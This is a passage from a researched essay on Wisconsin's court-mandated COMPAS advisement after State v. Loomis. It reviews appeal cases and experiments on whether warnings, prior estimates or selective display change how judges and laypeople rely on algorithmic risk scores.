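One reply is that a warning could influence even a judge who skipped it, because defense lawyers also read presentence reports and can use the warning in argument. Loomis's lawyers did so in their *Reply Brief* (2015), arguing that COMPAS was inappropriate at sentencing, "something the report itself recognizes." When a prosecutor cites a high score, a defense lawyer can point to the limitation in the same document.

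Lawyers can also supply details the warning lacks. Loomis's COMPAS report listed 21 questions and answers about his record, including one that put his earlier arrests at 12. A lawyer can check such answers against the file without knowing how the formula weighs them. An error there would be a much better reason to doubt the score than the warning's general caution about secrecy. This depends on the lawyer having the time and knowledge.

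Appeal courts can also use the written warning, by checking the judge's explanation against the limits it lists. In *Loomis*, however, the warning helped to protect the sentence, because the justices treated its presence in the report as proof that the judge knew those limits. If appeal courts assume that judges heed whatever is in the file, adding a warning could make a sentence harder to overturn without changing how the judge reached it.

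The limits on COMPAS also counted against Loomis when he asked the US Supreme Court to hear his case. The Solicitor General, who represents the federal government there, advised the Court not to take it. He argued that risk assessment raised new constitutional questions but that this was a poor case for settling them, according to the Wisconsin State Public Defender's *Solicitor General files amicus brief regarding COMPAS in Wisconsin v. Loomis* (2017). Wisconsin's court had approved COMPAS only for narrow purposes, and both that court and the trial judge had concluded that the sentence would have been the same without the score. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case on June 26, 2017, which left the Wisconsin ruling in place without endorsing it.

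### Appeals and the "same sentence" answer

The advisement rarely comes up in later appeals. The Wisconsin State Public Defender's blog summarizes sentencing decisions. Its entries from 2017 to 2019 and a later list of appeals over *Inaccurate information*, which runs to 2023, include no case about a missing or outdated advisement. Such a case could appear under another heading, and a trial judge could correct the omission without an appeal, so the lack of cases is only weak evidence that corrections staff always include the text.

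A defendant would have trouble winning on this ground anyway. Wisconsin courts have a settled test for a related complaint, that the judge used inaccurate information. The defendant must show that the information was wrong and prove by clear and convincing evidence that the judge actually relied on it. The sentence still stands if the state shows beyond a reasonable doubt that the error was harmless, for example because the judge would have imposed the same sentence without it. A missing advisement is a weaker complaint than a wrong score, because the score may be correct.

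The Wisconsin Court of Appeals' *State v. Thor L. Jepsen* (2020) shows how this test applies to a score that everyone agreed was wrong. Jepsen had pleaded no contest to third-degree sexual assault. His presentence report listed him as "low-moderate" risk on the Static-99R, a tool for sex offenders. The correct score was one point lower, which would have made him "low" risk. The prosecution and defense had recommended probation, but the judge sentenced him to three years in prison and five years of supervision. The judge later said he would have imposed the same sentence with the correct score.

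The appeal court upheld the sentence. The error took up one line of a 22-page report, and the judge had mentioned the score once in about 16 pages of remarks. He had focused on the seriousness of the crime and on Jepsen's lack of remorse and refusal to take responsibility. The court doubted that he had relied on the score at all, and added that the score did not bind him.

The conclusion is plausible on these facts, since the correct category was only one step lower and the judge had strong reasons of his own. But the same reasoning could defeat many other challenges. To keep the score from deciding the case, *Loomis* requires judges who use COMPAS to state independent reasons for the sentence. If they do, an appeal court can nearly always point to those reasons and find that a mistake about the score was harmless, which makes it difficult to prove that the score decided the case.

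Appeal courts also consider what judges say after someone has challenged the sentence. In *State v. Jonathan M. Kwiatkowski* (2021), a case without COMPAS, the Wisconsin Court of Appeals considered the trial judge's statements at a later hearing when it decided that any factual errors were harmless. The defendant, a corrections officer who had assaulted a woman under electronic monitoring, also complained that the judge had discounted a psychologist's opinion that he was unlikely to reoffend. The appeal court held that the judge had properly exercised discretion in giving the psychologist's analysis little weight. An appeal court that leaves the weight of risk evidence to the trial judge will seldom find that *w* was too high or too low.

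Some defendants do win a new sentencing. In 2016 the court of appeals ordered one for Patricia Enriquez, whose judge had searched the internet for her nursing licenses, found inaccurate information and called her character for honesty "miserable." Her sentence was far longer than the prosecution had recommended. The connection between the error and the sentence was easy to see. When a COMPAS score makes a judge slightly more pessimistic about a defendant, there will rarely be such clear evidence of its effect.

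A lawyer who overlooks a missing advisement at the hearing may lose the chance to raise it later. In *State v. Counihan*, the court of appeals held that the defendant had forfeited her complaint about the judge's research because her lawyer did not object at the hearing. The state's supreme court later modified that decision but affirmed the result. The defense receives presentence reports before the hearing, so a lawyer would have less excuse for not objecting to one.

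### When the judge discounts a low score

The advisement mainly guards against giving a high score too much weight, but judges can also dismiss a low one. That happened in *State v. Samsa* (2014), which the court of appeals decided before *Loomis*. Jordan Samsa had pleaded no contest to third-degree sexual assault of a 14-year-old. COMPAS rated his risk as low but his needs as high in several areas. According to midpage's summary of the case, the trial judge rejected the low risk score, treated the high needs as signs of danger, and imposed the maximum of five years in prison, followed by supervision.

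Samsa argued on appeal that the judge had misinterpreted the needs scales, but Presiding Judge Hoover rejected the argument in *State v Samsa*. The limitations in *Loomis* would not clearly have helped Samsa, because they refer to risk scores and Loomis had not challenged the needs assessment. A judge could obey them and still treat a need for drug treatment or a job as a reason for prison. The closest caution in the advisement is that Northpointe designed COMPAS for treatment and supervision, but it contains no explicit warning that a high need is not a measure of danger.

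Appeals cover only the sentences that defendants challenge, so they can't show how judges usually treat the score. In the Wisconsin data that Loudermilk Bhatia analyzed, people with higher risk levels did not receive longer sentences on average. This pattern would be expected whether judges obeyed the limitation on severity or never paid attention to COMPAS. It could even arise if judges added time for high scores, since an older person convicted of a very serious crime may score low and still receive a long sentence.

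### Limits in Indiana and Iowa

Wisconsin's court borrowed part of its approach from Indiana. In *Malenchik v. State* (2010), the Indiana Supreme Court held that scores should not serve as aggravating or mitigating circumstances or determine "the gross length of sentence." Judges could use them to decide how an offender would serve the sentence. Indiana's division is clearer than Wisconsin's because a judge can set the length from the crime and the offender's record before consulting the score. But if the options for serving a sentence include probation, a high score can still lead to prison.

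In *State v. Guise* (2018), Iowa's highest court also accepted a judge's use of a risk tool at sentencing and upheld the sentence. The tool, the Iowa Risk Revised, estimates an offender's risk of committing new crimes.

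## Experiments that test the Wisconsin warning

The Supreme Court of Wisconsin made the advisement mandatory without indicating that anyone had tested it, as Vaccaro and Waldo point out in *The Effects of Mixing Machine Learning and Human Judgement* (2019). Two experiments have since tested its wording on laypeople. Vaccaro and Waldo ran one of them. The other, in Engel and Grgić-Hlača's *Machine Advice with a Warning about Machine Limitations* (2021), is larger and tests more of the advisement. Neither experiment found that the court's wording helped participants predict who would reoffend.

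### Seven versions of the warning

Engel and Grgić-Hlača recruited 878 people in the United States with jury experience and gave them fifty past cases. The researchers knew whether each defendant had reoffended within two years. Participants saw a machine's prediction, estimated how likely the defendant was to reoffend, and decided whether to grant bail. The study also measured participants' confidence. In the basic setup, they first answered without the prediction and could change their answers after seeing it.

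The researchers tried the court's wording first, then changed the warning or the task:

| Version | Result |
|---|---|
| The court's warnings | Changed risk estimates and confidence, but not bail decisions |
| Warnings in plain language | Essentially the same |
| Added information about the tool's low accuracy | Essentially the same |
| The court's warnings, with no first decision | No change in bail decisions |
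| More defendants who had committed violent crimes | No change in the results |
| Feedback on outcomes and payment for correct answers | A small effect that could fairly easily be due to chance |
| Feedback, payment and strong graphical warnings | Participants followed the advice less, especially when it was closer to the truth |

The first result makes it unlikely that participants skipped the warning, since people who had not read it would have had no reason to change their estimates. The second suggests that jargon was not the main obstacle.

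Telling people about the tool's low accuracy also failed to change their decisions, although the omission of this information looks like one of the advisement's main defects. People can't easily use an accuracy figure without knowing how accurate they are themselves. In the 2019 experiment by Grgić-Hlača, Engel and Gummadi, participants were right less often than the program. Someone who learns that a tool is wrong in a third of cases may trust it less, even if her own judgment is wrong more often.

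The version with no first decision matters because people who have already committed to an answer may be reluctant to change it, which leaves little influence for a warning to reduce. In the 2019 experiment, participants changed only about 4 of their 50 predictions, so a warning that halved the program's influence would have prevented about two changes per person. Without a first decision, participants see the program's prediction from the start, as judges often do, so it could influence them more. The court's warnings still did not change their bail decisions.

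Each comparison involved only some of the 878 participants, so the experiment could have missed a small effect on bail decisions. But the results for the first five versions don't suggest that a clearer or more informative warning would have worked much better than the court's.

### How an estimate can move without changing the decision

A warning can change someone's estimate of risk without changing the bail decision, because bail is a yes-or-no choice. Suppose a participant refuses bail whenever she thinks the chance of a new crime is above 50 percent. She starts from her own guess and moves part of the way toward the tool's estimate:

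final estimate = own guess + weight × (tool's estimate − own guess)

Now suppose a warning lowers the weight she gives the tool from 0.5 to 0.3. Here are five invented defendants:

| Defendant | Own guess | Tool's estimate | Final estimate without warning | Final estimate with warning | Bail |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20% | 40% | 30% | 26% | Granted either way |
| B | 30% | 50% | 40% | 36% | Granted either way |
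| C | 44% | 60% | 52% | 49% | Refused without the warning, granted with it |
| D | 40% | 80% | 60% | 52% | Refused either way |
| E | 80% | 60% | 70% | 74% | Refused either way |

The warning reduces the judge's reliance on the tool by two-fifths and changes all five of her estimates, but it changes her bail decision only for C. D's estimate moves the most, but he stays in jail because it remains above 50 percent. E's estimate goes up because the tool's estimate of his risk was lower than her own. If a defendant like E had an estimate just below the threshold, the warning could lead her to refuse bail.

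This explains how a warning could change estimates without changing decisions, but less well if the effect on estimates was large. Among fifty cases, some defendants should be close to any given participant's threshold, as C is, so a large shift in estimates would probably have changed enough decisions for the researchers to notice. The shift may have been small, or some decisions may have changed from granting bail to refusing it while others changed the opposite way, offsetting each other. Participants may also have based their decisions on something other than their stated estimates, such as the seriousness of the charge.

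The change in confidence is also hard to interpret. A participant who became less sure still had to grant or refuse bail. A judge who doubts a score can ask the lawyers about it or look more closely at the defendant's record, so lower confidence could matter more in court than it did in the experiment.

The bail result is an imperfect guide to sentencing, where Wisconsin requires the warning. A prison term can vary by small amounts. If a judge added one month for every 10 points of estimated risk, the warning would shorten D's sentence by 0.8 months, even though it didn't change the outcome of his bail hearing. The choice between probation and prison is more like bail, because a judge's estimate can change a lot without changing the outcome.

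### A stronger warning that did harm

Strong graphical warnings, combined with feedback and payment, made participants follow the advice less. But the more accurately the advice predicted what the defendant later did, the less they followed it.

Suppose two defendants both reoffend, and the tool had scored one 9 out of 10 and the other 4. The 9 was better advice, so a useful warning would make people more skeptical of the 4. Participants who saw the strong warnings relied on the tool less on average, but the drop tended to be largest for advice like the 9, which could have helped them.

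One possible reason is that extreme predictions are often the most accurate. If a tool gives each of 100 people a 90 percent chance of reoffending and 90 of them do, its prediction is off by 10 points for those 90 and by 90 points for the other 10, an average of 18 points. If it gives another group a 60 percent chance and 60 percent reoffend, the average error is 48 points. A person who has become wary of the tool may still accept the 60 percent prediction but reject the 90 percent one, even though it is more accurate.

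Feedback may also have contributed to the harm, as it did in Green and Chen's second experiment. Engel and Grgić-Hlača added the strong warnings to a version that already had feedback and payment, so their result does not show what the warnings would do alone.

The result could also be due to chance, because the researchers tried so many versions. Seven independent comparisons, each with a 5 percent chance of a false positive, would have about a 30 percent chance of producing at least one. But feedback and payment had already produced a small effect before the researchers added the strong warnings, which makes chance a less convincing explanation for the larger effect.

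The finding is therefore weak evidence that a bolder warning would make Wisconsin's sentences worse, but it is a good reason not to judge a warning by whether it reduces reliance on risk scores. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang's results for bail judges suggest the same.

### One sentence from the advisement

Vaccaro and Waldo tested a much shorter warning. They divided 225 online workers into three groups of 75 and showed everyone the same 40 profiles of real defendants from Broward County, Florida. Each profile listed the defendant's race, sex, age, charge and criminal record. The first group saw only the profiles, the second also saw the COMPAS scores, and the third saw the scores with a disclaimer underneath.

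The disclaimer was a single sentence containing the advisement's caution about minority offenders. It left out the other four cautions.

Workers gave each defendant a risk score of their own and predicted whether he or she would commit another crime within two years. Their yes-or-no predictions were right this often:

| What workers saw | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Profile only | 54.2% |
| Profile and score | 51.0% |
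| Profile, score and disclaimer | 53.5% |
| COMPAS alone | 65.0% |

The differences between the three groups of workers were small enough to be due to chance, so the data do not show that the score made people perform slightly worse or that the disclaimer mostly reversed that effect.

The results do not rule out a useful effect. The reported p-value implies a margin of error of about 3.4 points for the 2.5-point difference between the groups with and without the disclaimer, so the disclaimer could have improved accuracy by almost 6 points or reduced it by about 1.

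At the end of the study, Vaccaro and Waldo asked participants how they had used the scores. Some had ignored them, while others had relied on them heavily, used them as a starting point, or checked their own opinions against them. Nobody mentioned the disclaimer. This fits earlier research cited by Vaccaro and Waldo, which found that people often skim such text. But the question was about the scores, so participants could have read the disclaimer and not thought to mention it.

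Engel and Grgić-Hlača found that the court's warnings changed risk estimates, so a longer text may do more than a single sentence about race. Vaccaro and Waldo also collected risk estimates, but for the group with the disclaimer they report only the accuracy of the yes-or-no answers, so a similar change in estimates might not appear in their results.

The disclaimer also gave workers a reason to doubt high scores for Black defendants, but no clear reason to reconsider scores for white defendants. A worker who took the disclaimer seriously might have changed many predictions for Black defendants and none for white defendants. Vaccaro and Waldo do not report the results separately by race, and such a response could easily go unnoticed in a single accuracy rate for all 40 defendants.

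The payments did little to encourage workers to follow the tool. Each worker received $1, and those who got more than 65 percent of their predictions right received a $2 bonus. With 40 defendants, the bonus required at least 27 correct answers, while workers without the score averaged about 22. If COMPAS's 65 percent accuracy refers to the same 40 defendants, a worker who copied it every time would have gotten 26 right and missed the bonus by one.

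### Why accuracy is a weak measure of reliance

A warning can change how much people rely on a score without changing how often they are right. Suppose a worker and the tool disagree about 10 defendants, and each is right about five of them. The worker will get five right whether she ignores the tool or copies it every time.

COMPAS was more accurate than Vaccaro and Waldo's workers, so copying it would have made them more accurate. But relying on it partially may change accuracy too little for a study of this size to detect. When participants in the 2019 experiment by Grgić-Hlača and colleagues saw a similar program's predictions, their agreement with it rose by 5.6 percentage points and their accuracy by only 1.4. If a warning had halved both increases, accuracy would have fallen by 0.7 points. The margin of error in Vaccaro and Waldo's comparison is almost five times that.

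It is also hard to tell from accuracy whether the warning worked as intended, because relying less on the score helps people who trusted it too much and harms those who gave it the right weight, and an average can include both groups.

The workers' own risk ratings would allow a better test. Researchers could measure how steeply those ratings rose with the COMPAS score and compare the slopes for workers with and without the disclaimer. If the disclaimer reduced reliance, the slope should be flatter for workers who saw it. More serious records would raise ratings in both groups, but that should not create a difference between them. In the simple model of reliance, this comparison would distinguish a lower *w* from a general shift toward leniency.

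### Moving the scores by three points

Vaccaro and Waldo's second experiment shows how much the scores could have influenced workers without the effect appearing in the accuracy rates. They showed new workers the same 40 defendants but altered the COMPAS scores. One group saw the real score minus 3, with a minimum of 0, and the other saw the real score plus 3, with a maximum of 10. A defendant with a real score of 5 appeared as a 2 to some workers and an 8 to others.

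Workers who saw the low scores gave defendants an average rating of 3.88, while those who saw the high scores gave the same defendants an average of 5.96. This 2.08-point gap is strong evidence that the scores influenced the ratings. Workers without much knowledge of criminal justice relied heavily on the score they saw, even when the researchers had moved it well away from the tool's real prediction.

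Psychologists measure this kind of influence with an anchoring index:

anchoring index = difference in estimates ÷ difference in the numbers shown

Vaccaro and Waldo report an average index of 57 percent, which would mean that workers' ratings moved by more than half a point for every one-point change in the score. The index appears lower when calculated from the average ratings. The altered scores differed by 6 points for defendants in the middle of the scale, but by less near the ends, because they could not go below 0 or above 10. If the real scores were spread evenly from 1 to 10, the average difference would be 5.1 points. Dividing the 2.08-point difference in average ratings by 5.1 gives an index of about 41 percent, which is still a substantial influence.

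Vaccaro and Waldo call the effect anchoring, but some of it may have been reasonable trust in the score. The classic anchoring experiments used numbers that contained no relevant information. In one, people spun a rigged roulette wheel before guessing what percentage of the United Nations' members were African countries. Those who spun a 10 guessed 25 percent on average, and those who spun a 65 guessed 45 percent. In a study of judges, a roll of loaded dice moved the average sentence for shoplifting from five months to eight.

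A COMPAS score contains relevant information, and the workers had no way to know that the researchers had changed it, so they had good reason to raise their estimates when a defendant scored an 8. To measure how much of the gap was anchoring in the narrower sense, the researchers would have had to tell some workers that the numbers were random.

A convincing reason to doubt a score should reduce its influence on people who follow it because they think it is accurate. But if the number affects their estimates even when they do not trust it, a warning will probably leave some of that influence in place. The dice study suggests that judges can be influenced by a number they have no reason to trust, so a judge could accept every caution in the advisement and still give a higher risk estimate after seeing a 9 than after seeing a 3.

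The second experiment did not test this possibility, because nobody in it saw a warning. A test would need four groups, with participants seeing either a low or a high score, with or without the warning. If the gap between ratings for low and high scores is 2.08 points without the warning and 1.04 with it, the warning has halved the score's influence. If both ratings fall by a point and the gap stays the same, the warning has only made people more lenient.

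Even that experiment would need to be fairly large. Judging by the uncertainty around Vaccaro and Waldo's averages, four groups about the size of theirs would give a margin of error of about 1.1 points for the change in the gap. With groups that size, the experiment could barely detect a warning that halved the score's influence and would probably miss a weaker one.

### Whether judges would respond differently

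Neither test of the Wisconsin warning included sitting judges, and no replication or equivalent test with judges seems to have appeared between 2022 and 2026. Other experiments give some idea of how judges might respond to the warning, but none is similar enough to settle the question.

*Judicial Decision-Making* (Engel 2022), a survey of experiments, finds that judges are subject to anchoring and struggle to ignore inadmissible evidence. In one study it describes, changing the validity and reliability of expert testimony did not affect how judges responded to it. That result is discouraging for a warning that asks judges to weigh a score by how well researchers have validated it.

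Judges do not share every weakness of laypeople. In a study Engel describes, attitudes on prominent political issues influenced the legal decisions of laypeople but not those of judges. Judges also have to justify their decisions and follow rules of procedure, which most experiments leave out. These differences could make judges pay more attention to an official warning, but could also make them more likely to mention it in their reasons than to act on it.

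The nearest test with judges is *If it didn't happen, why would I change my decision?* (2022), which studied how eight judges responded to counterfactual explanations of the PSA. These explanations describe how a score would change if a fact about the defendant were different, for example if he had no pending charge. The judges were initially confused about what the explanations meant. In a second round, four judges received more training and could then summarize the explanations correctly, but the training did not change their decisions.

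These judges therefore understood the extra information about a score without changing what they did. That resembles the plain-language result with jurors, but eight judges are too few to show how common the response is, and all of them already had experience with the PSA. An explanation also differs from a warning because it can help a judge see why a score is high without giving any reason to doubt it.

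### The limits on sentencing

Participants in the experiments on the Wisconsin warning made bail decisions or predicted crime, so the experiments could not test whether the warning keeps the score out of a sentence, which is largely what the limitations in *Loomis* are about. A judge may accept that a defendant is likely to reoffend and still obey the limitations by leaving the prison term unchanged. A warning could also lower the judge's estimate of risk without stopping that estimate from influencing the term.

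To obey the limitation, a judge must use the score for one purpose and disregard it for another in the same hearing. De Beuf, van Es and colleagues (2025) write in *Justice at Risk?* that they know of no study of whether people can disregard risk information when told to. Their experiments examined a related problem in Belgium and the Netherlands, where courts can see a defendant's risk assessment before they decide whether he is guilty, although his risk of future crime should not affect that decision.

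De Beuf and colleagues gave 604 students and 75 other Belgians eligible for jury service a serious assault case with inconclusive evidence. Some participants read that the defendant had a low risk of reoffending, some that he had a high risk, and some nothing about his risk. The information did not measurably change how many found him guilty. But participants who read that he was low-risk found his claim of innocence more believable, and people who believed him more were less likely to convict him.

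Risk information can therefore affect a judgment for which it is irrelevant, even when the final decision does not clearly change. The participants were not told to ignore it, so an instruction might have prevented the effect. A Wisconsin judge also has a harder task than they did, because the judge may legitimately use the score to set conditions of supervision and so cannot simply put it out of mind.

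### Real files and repeated warnings

Participants in both experiments saw a warning soon after they first heard about the tool. The workers in Vaccaro and Waldo's experiment saw the disclaimer with each of 40 defendants, but probably finished the task in about 15 minutes. No experiment has run long enough to show whether judges stop noticing an advisement they see for years.

The advisement could also be easier to miss in a real presentence report, which is long, whereas the workers' disclaimer appeared directly below the score. Neither experiment included lawyers, who might make a caution more persuasive by explaining why it matters for a particular defendant.

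An experiment could vary both the score and the advisement in otherwise identical presentence reports, then ask judges what type and length of sentence they would impose. Finding enough judges would be difficult. The study by Skeem and colleagues had 340, and its estimates still had a wide margin of error. A study of similar size on the advisement could miss even a moderately large change in how much the score affects the choice between probation and incarceration.

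## Warnings in other settings and other ways to change reliance

Judges often have to disregard information they have seen. A judge usually has to look at evidence to rule on whether it is admissible, and in a trial without a jury the same judge then decides the case. How well judges disregard such information is the closest evidence on whether they could obey the limitations in *Loomis*. In *Can Judges Ignore Inadmissible Information?* (2005), Wistrich, Guthrie and Rachlinski tested this ability in 265 judges at five judicial conferences.

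### Information that judges may not use

The judges read short written cases and ruled on them. For each case, some judges read a version with information that the law told them to ignore, and others read the same case without it. In most cases, the judges who saw the information first had to rule on whether it was admissible. The right-hand column covers judges who ruled it out, or whom the law required to ignore it:

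| Information | Ruling | Judges who did not see it | Judges who saw it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Injured man's demand for $175,000 in settlement talks | Average damages | $1,396,000 | $612,000 |
| The same man's demand for $10 million | Average damages | $808,000 | $2,210,000 |
| Private talk with a lawyer that undermined the plaintiff's claim | Found for the plaintiff | 56% | 29% |
| Sexual history of a woman who reported an assault | Convicted | 49% | 20% |
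| Injured man's old fraud conviction | Average damages | $778,000 | $685,000 |
| Facts a defendant revealed under a cooperation deal | Average sentence | 78 months | 86 months |
| Drugs and a gun found in a car search | Found the search justified | 24% | 28% |
| Confession after police refused to call a lawyer | Convicted | 18% | 21% |

The settlement demands, the private talk, the sexual history and the cooperation deal all clearly affected the rulings. The effect of the old conviction was weaker and could be due to chance. The judges managed to ignore the confession and the results of the search, or came close enough that the experiment detected no difference.

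The cooperation deal is the closest parallel to a Wisconsin sentencing. A man convicted of possessing methamphetamine had told prosecutors that he had also helped make the drug and that a 15-year-old girl had tried it. The prosecutors had promised not to use this information against him, but then asked for a higher sentencing range anyway. Thirteen of 15 judges correctly refused, but seven of those 13 gave more than the minimum sentence in the original range. In the comparison group, all 12 judges who stayed within that range gave the minimum. The groups were tiny, but chance is unlikely to explain the difference. A judge can therefore apply a rule correctly and still let the forbidden information influence the sentence.

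The comparison is less reliable in some of the other cases. A third of the judges who heard the private talk ruled it admissible. The table leaves them out, and the remaining judges may have differed from the comparison group in ways besides having heard it. The settlement cases avoid this problem because every judge read in the materials that the demands were inadmissible.

Wistrich and colleagues suggest that judges did better when an appeal court was likely to check their ruling. Appeal courts can readily overturn a conviction or a finding that a search was justified, but they seldom change an award of damages or a sentence within the permitted range. If this is right, it is discouraging for the warnings that *Loomis* requires, because Wisconsin's appeal courts rarely second-guess a sentence. But the researchers proposed the explanation after seeing results for only seven kinds of information.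 The search experiment had only a 57 percent chance of detecting a true difference of 20 percentage points, so the judges in it may have done worse than they appear to have done.

### Disregarding and discounting

The limitation on using COMPAS to decide how severe a sentence should be resembles an order to disregard the score, while the advisement's five cautions are meant only to reduce the weight judges give it.

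An order to disregard information is easier to understand than a caution about it, but may be harder to accept. Courts exclude much of the information in these experiments for reasons other than accuracy, such as protecting people's freedom to speak openly with a lawyer. A judge who hears a plaintiff privately admit that he has no case must then ignore something true and important. A caution gives the judge a reason to believe the information less, so following it does not conflict with reaching the right answer.

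After reviewing studies of jurors and other laypeople, Wistrich and colleagues concluded that people are better at ignoring information when something has cast doubt on its credibility. Temple Law School's *Pay No Attention to the Man Behind the Curtain* quotes a review of juror experiments, which found that inadmissible evidence still had a small but robust influence after the judge told jurors to ignore it. When the evidence favored the prosecution, the instruction worked better if the judge gave a reason. In other studies, some jurors overcorrected and favored the objecting party more than jurors who never heard the evidence did.

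Judges who struggle to disregard credible information might therefore still be able to discount a score they have reason to doubt. But settlement demands influenced judges even though a lawyer's opening demand is a bargaining position and a poor measure of pain and suffering. The $10 million demand nearly tripled the average award. A COMPAS score could likewise influence judges who have good reason to distrust it.

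### A warning that reduced errors

Some warnings about automated advice have worked. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (Vicente and Matute, 2026) describes three experiments in which laypeople diagnosed an invented disease by deciding whether dark or light cells were more common in pictures of tissue. A fictitious artificial intelligence (AI) system recommended an answer for each of the first 60 pictures. It was wrong about ten of them, which all had the same 60–40 mix of colors. Participants then classified 25 more pictures without its help.

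In the first experiment, with 175 students, one group read that 20 percent of the recommendations were wrong, another read that 80 percent were correct, and a third read nothing about accuracy. The second experiment, with 198 people recruited online, used a general warning closer to Wisconsin's. Before the task, everyone read that such systems can help to reduce human error. Half also read that the systems "are not infallible" and can be biased and make mistakes. The warning appeared once, on its own screen. The third experiment repeated this with 243 people and added a group that read the warning but received no recommendations.

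The table shows how often people misclassified the kind of picture that the AI always got wrong:

| Experiment and group | With the AI's advice | After the AI was switched off |
|---|---|---|
| 1: no accuracy figure | 29% | 19% |
| 1: "80% correct" | 20% | 13% |
| 1: "20% wrong" | 13% | 7% |
| 2: no warning | 30% | 28% |
| 2: warning | 17% | 14% |
| 3: no warning | 35% | 24% |
| 3: warning | 32% | 15% |
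| 3: warning, no AI at any stage | 4% | 6% |

The second experiment is good evidence for the warning, which roughly halved the errors. The third is much weaker evidence. While the AI was giving advice, the warning reduced errors by only 3 percentage points, which could easily be due to chance. The direct test of whether the warning kept people from repeating the AI's mistakes later is to compare the warned and unwarned groups, and that difference was not significant either. Vicente and Matute conclude that the warning did protect people, because only the unwarned group differed significantly from people who had never used the AI. The margins of error are wide enough that the warning could have had the same modest benefit in both experiments.

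The wording probably does not explain why this warning did better than Wisconsin's, since this one was shorter and just as vague about what to do. The timing of the advice probably does not explain it either. Participants saw the AI's advice together with each picture, much as in the version of Engel and Grgić-Hlača's experiment where participants did not decide before seeing the advice. In that version, the court's warnings did not change bail decisions.

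A more likely explanation is that people could check the AI's advice by looking at the picture. Participants had practiced with feedback, and those who worked alone classified about 97 percent of the first 60 pictures correctly, compared with the AI's 83 percent. A warning that made them look again usually led them to the right answer, and ignoring the AI barely reduced their accuracy. Vaccaro and Waldo's workers, by contrast, were right only 54 percent of the time when they predicted crime without a score, so a second look at the profile would not have helped them much.

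The same study includes a small test of this explanation. After the AI was switched off, participants also saw pictures with equal numbers of dark and light cells, which have no right answer. In the second experiment, people without a warning classified these pictures in line with the AI's earlier mistakes 66 percent of the time, compared with 59 percent for people with a warning. That difference could be due to chance, so it is not clear that the warning helped with pictures that looking harder could not settle.

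*To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2024) found a similar contrast with advice from a language model. Its 400 participants answered logic questions from a law school entrance test and estimated how many beans were in a jar. They gave their own answer, saw the advice, which was sometimes wrong, and answered again. For some participants, the advice carried a disclaimer encouraging them to verify it. The disclaimer helped people judge when to follow the advice for the logic questions but not for the bean estimates. This fits the same explanation, because a careful reader can check an argument but can't count beans that are hidden from view. Bo and colleagues also tested two other ways of presenting the advice and found that reducing reliance on bad advice generally reduced the use of good advice too.

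In their review *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026) found that general warnings had the weakest and most mixed effects of the methods they covered. In one study, a notice that ChatGPT can make mistakes did not change how medical students used its diagnostic advice. Telling people where a system tends to fail looked more promising. It improved their use of the system's advice in three kinds of task, although the evidence is still limited.

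Wisconsin's advisement could do something similar by including the *Loomis* opinion's point about young, unemployed people who score high for violence despite having no violent record. A judge can check whether a defendant fits that description but not whether he will reoffend, so even a well-targeted warning would probably help less here than with tissue samples or logic questions.

### Requiring reasons

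A court could also change reliance by requiring judges to give a reason for each override, which makes it easier to follow the score than to reject it. Kentucky has tried a minimal version of this requirement with real judges, but introduced it together with the recommendation to release, so its separate effect is unknown. Virginia requires judges to justify departures from its guidelines, but not from the tool's recommendation.

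The requirement's main drawback is that it discourages good overrides as well as bad ones, including those of the few judges who beat the algorithm in Angelova, Dobbie and Yang's study. A theoretical paper, *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences* (2022), gives another reason for caution. People tend to mind losses more than they value equal gains, and a recommendation can change what feels like a loss. A judge may therefore dread a mistake more if she made it against advice, and follow the recommendation more often than its accuracy justifies. Having to defend each override in writing could add to that pressure.

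Informal pressure can have the same effect. One judge interviewed for *If it didn't happen, why would I change my decision?* said they had been asked to defer to the PSA, although its sponsor says judges don't have to follow it. Such a request would work against a caution in the file.

Requiring judges to give reasons for following a score, as Justice Abrahamson proposed in *Loomis*, discourages reliance on it. If Wistrich and colleagues are right that judges are better at ignoring information they aren't allowed to consider when an appeal court may check their work, such explanations could help, but only if appeal courts examined them closely.

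### Deciding before seeing the score

Green and Chen's online workers predicted best when they made their own estimate before seeing the score. They also showed almost no racial gap in how the score influenced them in that version. Noti and Chen (2022), in *Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers*, repeated it as part of a larger experiment and again found that it led to better predictions than having no score. But when they reexamined Green and Chen's data, they found that the workers' first estimates were more accurate than the tool's in 36 percent of cases. In about a third of those cases, seeing the score made the estimate worse.

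Making a first estimate also did not keep people's judgment independent for long. Workers who were not shown a score predicted zero risk 10.5 percent of the time, and those predictions were more accurate than average. Workers who always saw the score after their first estimate learned to almost never predict zero, because the tool never did.

In a Wisconsin court, the judge could write down the length of any prison term before opening the COMPAS pages, then use the score to choose treatment and conditions of supervision. This would suit the limit on using the score to decide severity better than asking the judge to read the score and then disregard it. It would also leave a record of whether the score changed the sentence. The procedure would take some extra time, and the court would have to change how it delivers the report. Lawyers would also have to avoid mentioning the score before the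 judge writes down the term.

Wistrich and colleagues recommend a stricter separation for inadmissible evidence, with one judge handling settlement talks and disputes over evidence and another deciding the case. Some courts already divide work this way. The judge deciding the case then doesn't see information they must not use, but two judges have to learn the same case.

### Showing the score only when it may help

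Noti and Chen also tested a system that decides case by case whether to show the score. They had 1,096 online workers each assess 50 real defendants and estimate the risk that each defendant would miss court or be arrested again before trial. After a worker made a first estimate, the system compared it with the tool's prediction and the facts of the case. It showed the prediction only if it calculated that the tool was likely to be more accurate than the worker. The system was trained on 6,250 predictions from an earlier experiment.

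The grades below use Green and Chen's scale, on which a perfect estimate earns 1. For the error rates, an estimate above 30 percent counts as high risk:

| When workers saw the tool's prediction | Average grade | Rated high-risk among people who stayed out of trouble | Rated low-risk among people who got into trouble |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 0.719 | 53% | 36% |
| Always, after a first estimate | 0.770 | 38% | 42% |
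| In cases chosen at random | 0.755 | 39% | 44% |
| When the system expected it to help | 0.781 | 23% | 51% |
| Whenever the tool really was more accurate | 0.825 | 20% | 38% |

The selective system produced better estimates than always showing the prediction, even though it showed the prediction in only 37 percent of cases. The last version is an upper limit that no court could reach, because it used information about what each defendant went on to do.

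About 33 of every 100 defendants in the data got into trouble. Compared with always showing the prediction, the selective system would wrongly rate about 10 fewer defendants per 100 as high-risk but miss about 3 more who got into trouble. Whether that is an improvement depends on how a court weighs unnecessary detention against new crimes and missed hearings.

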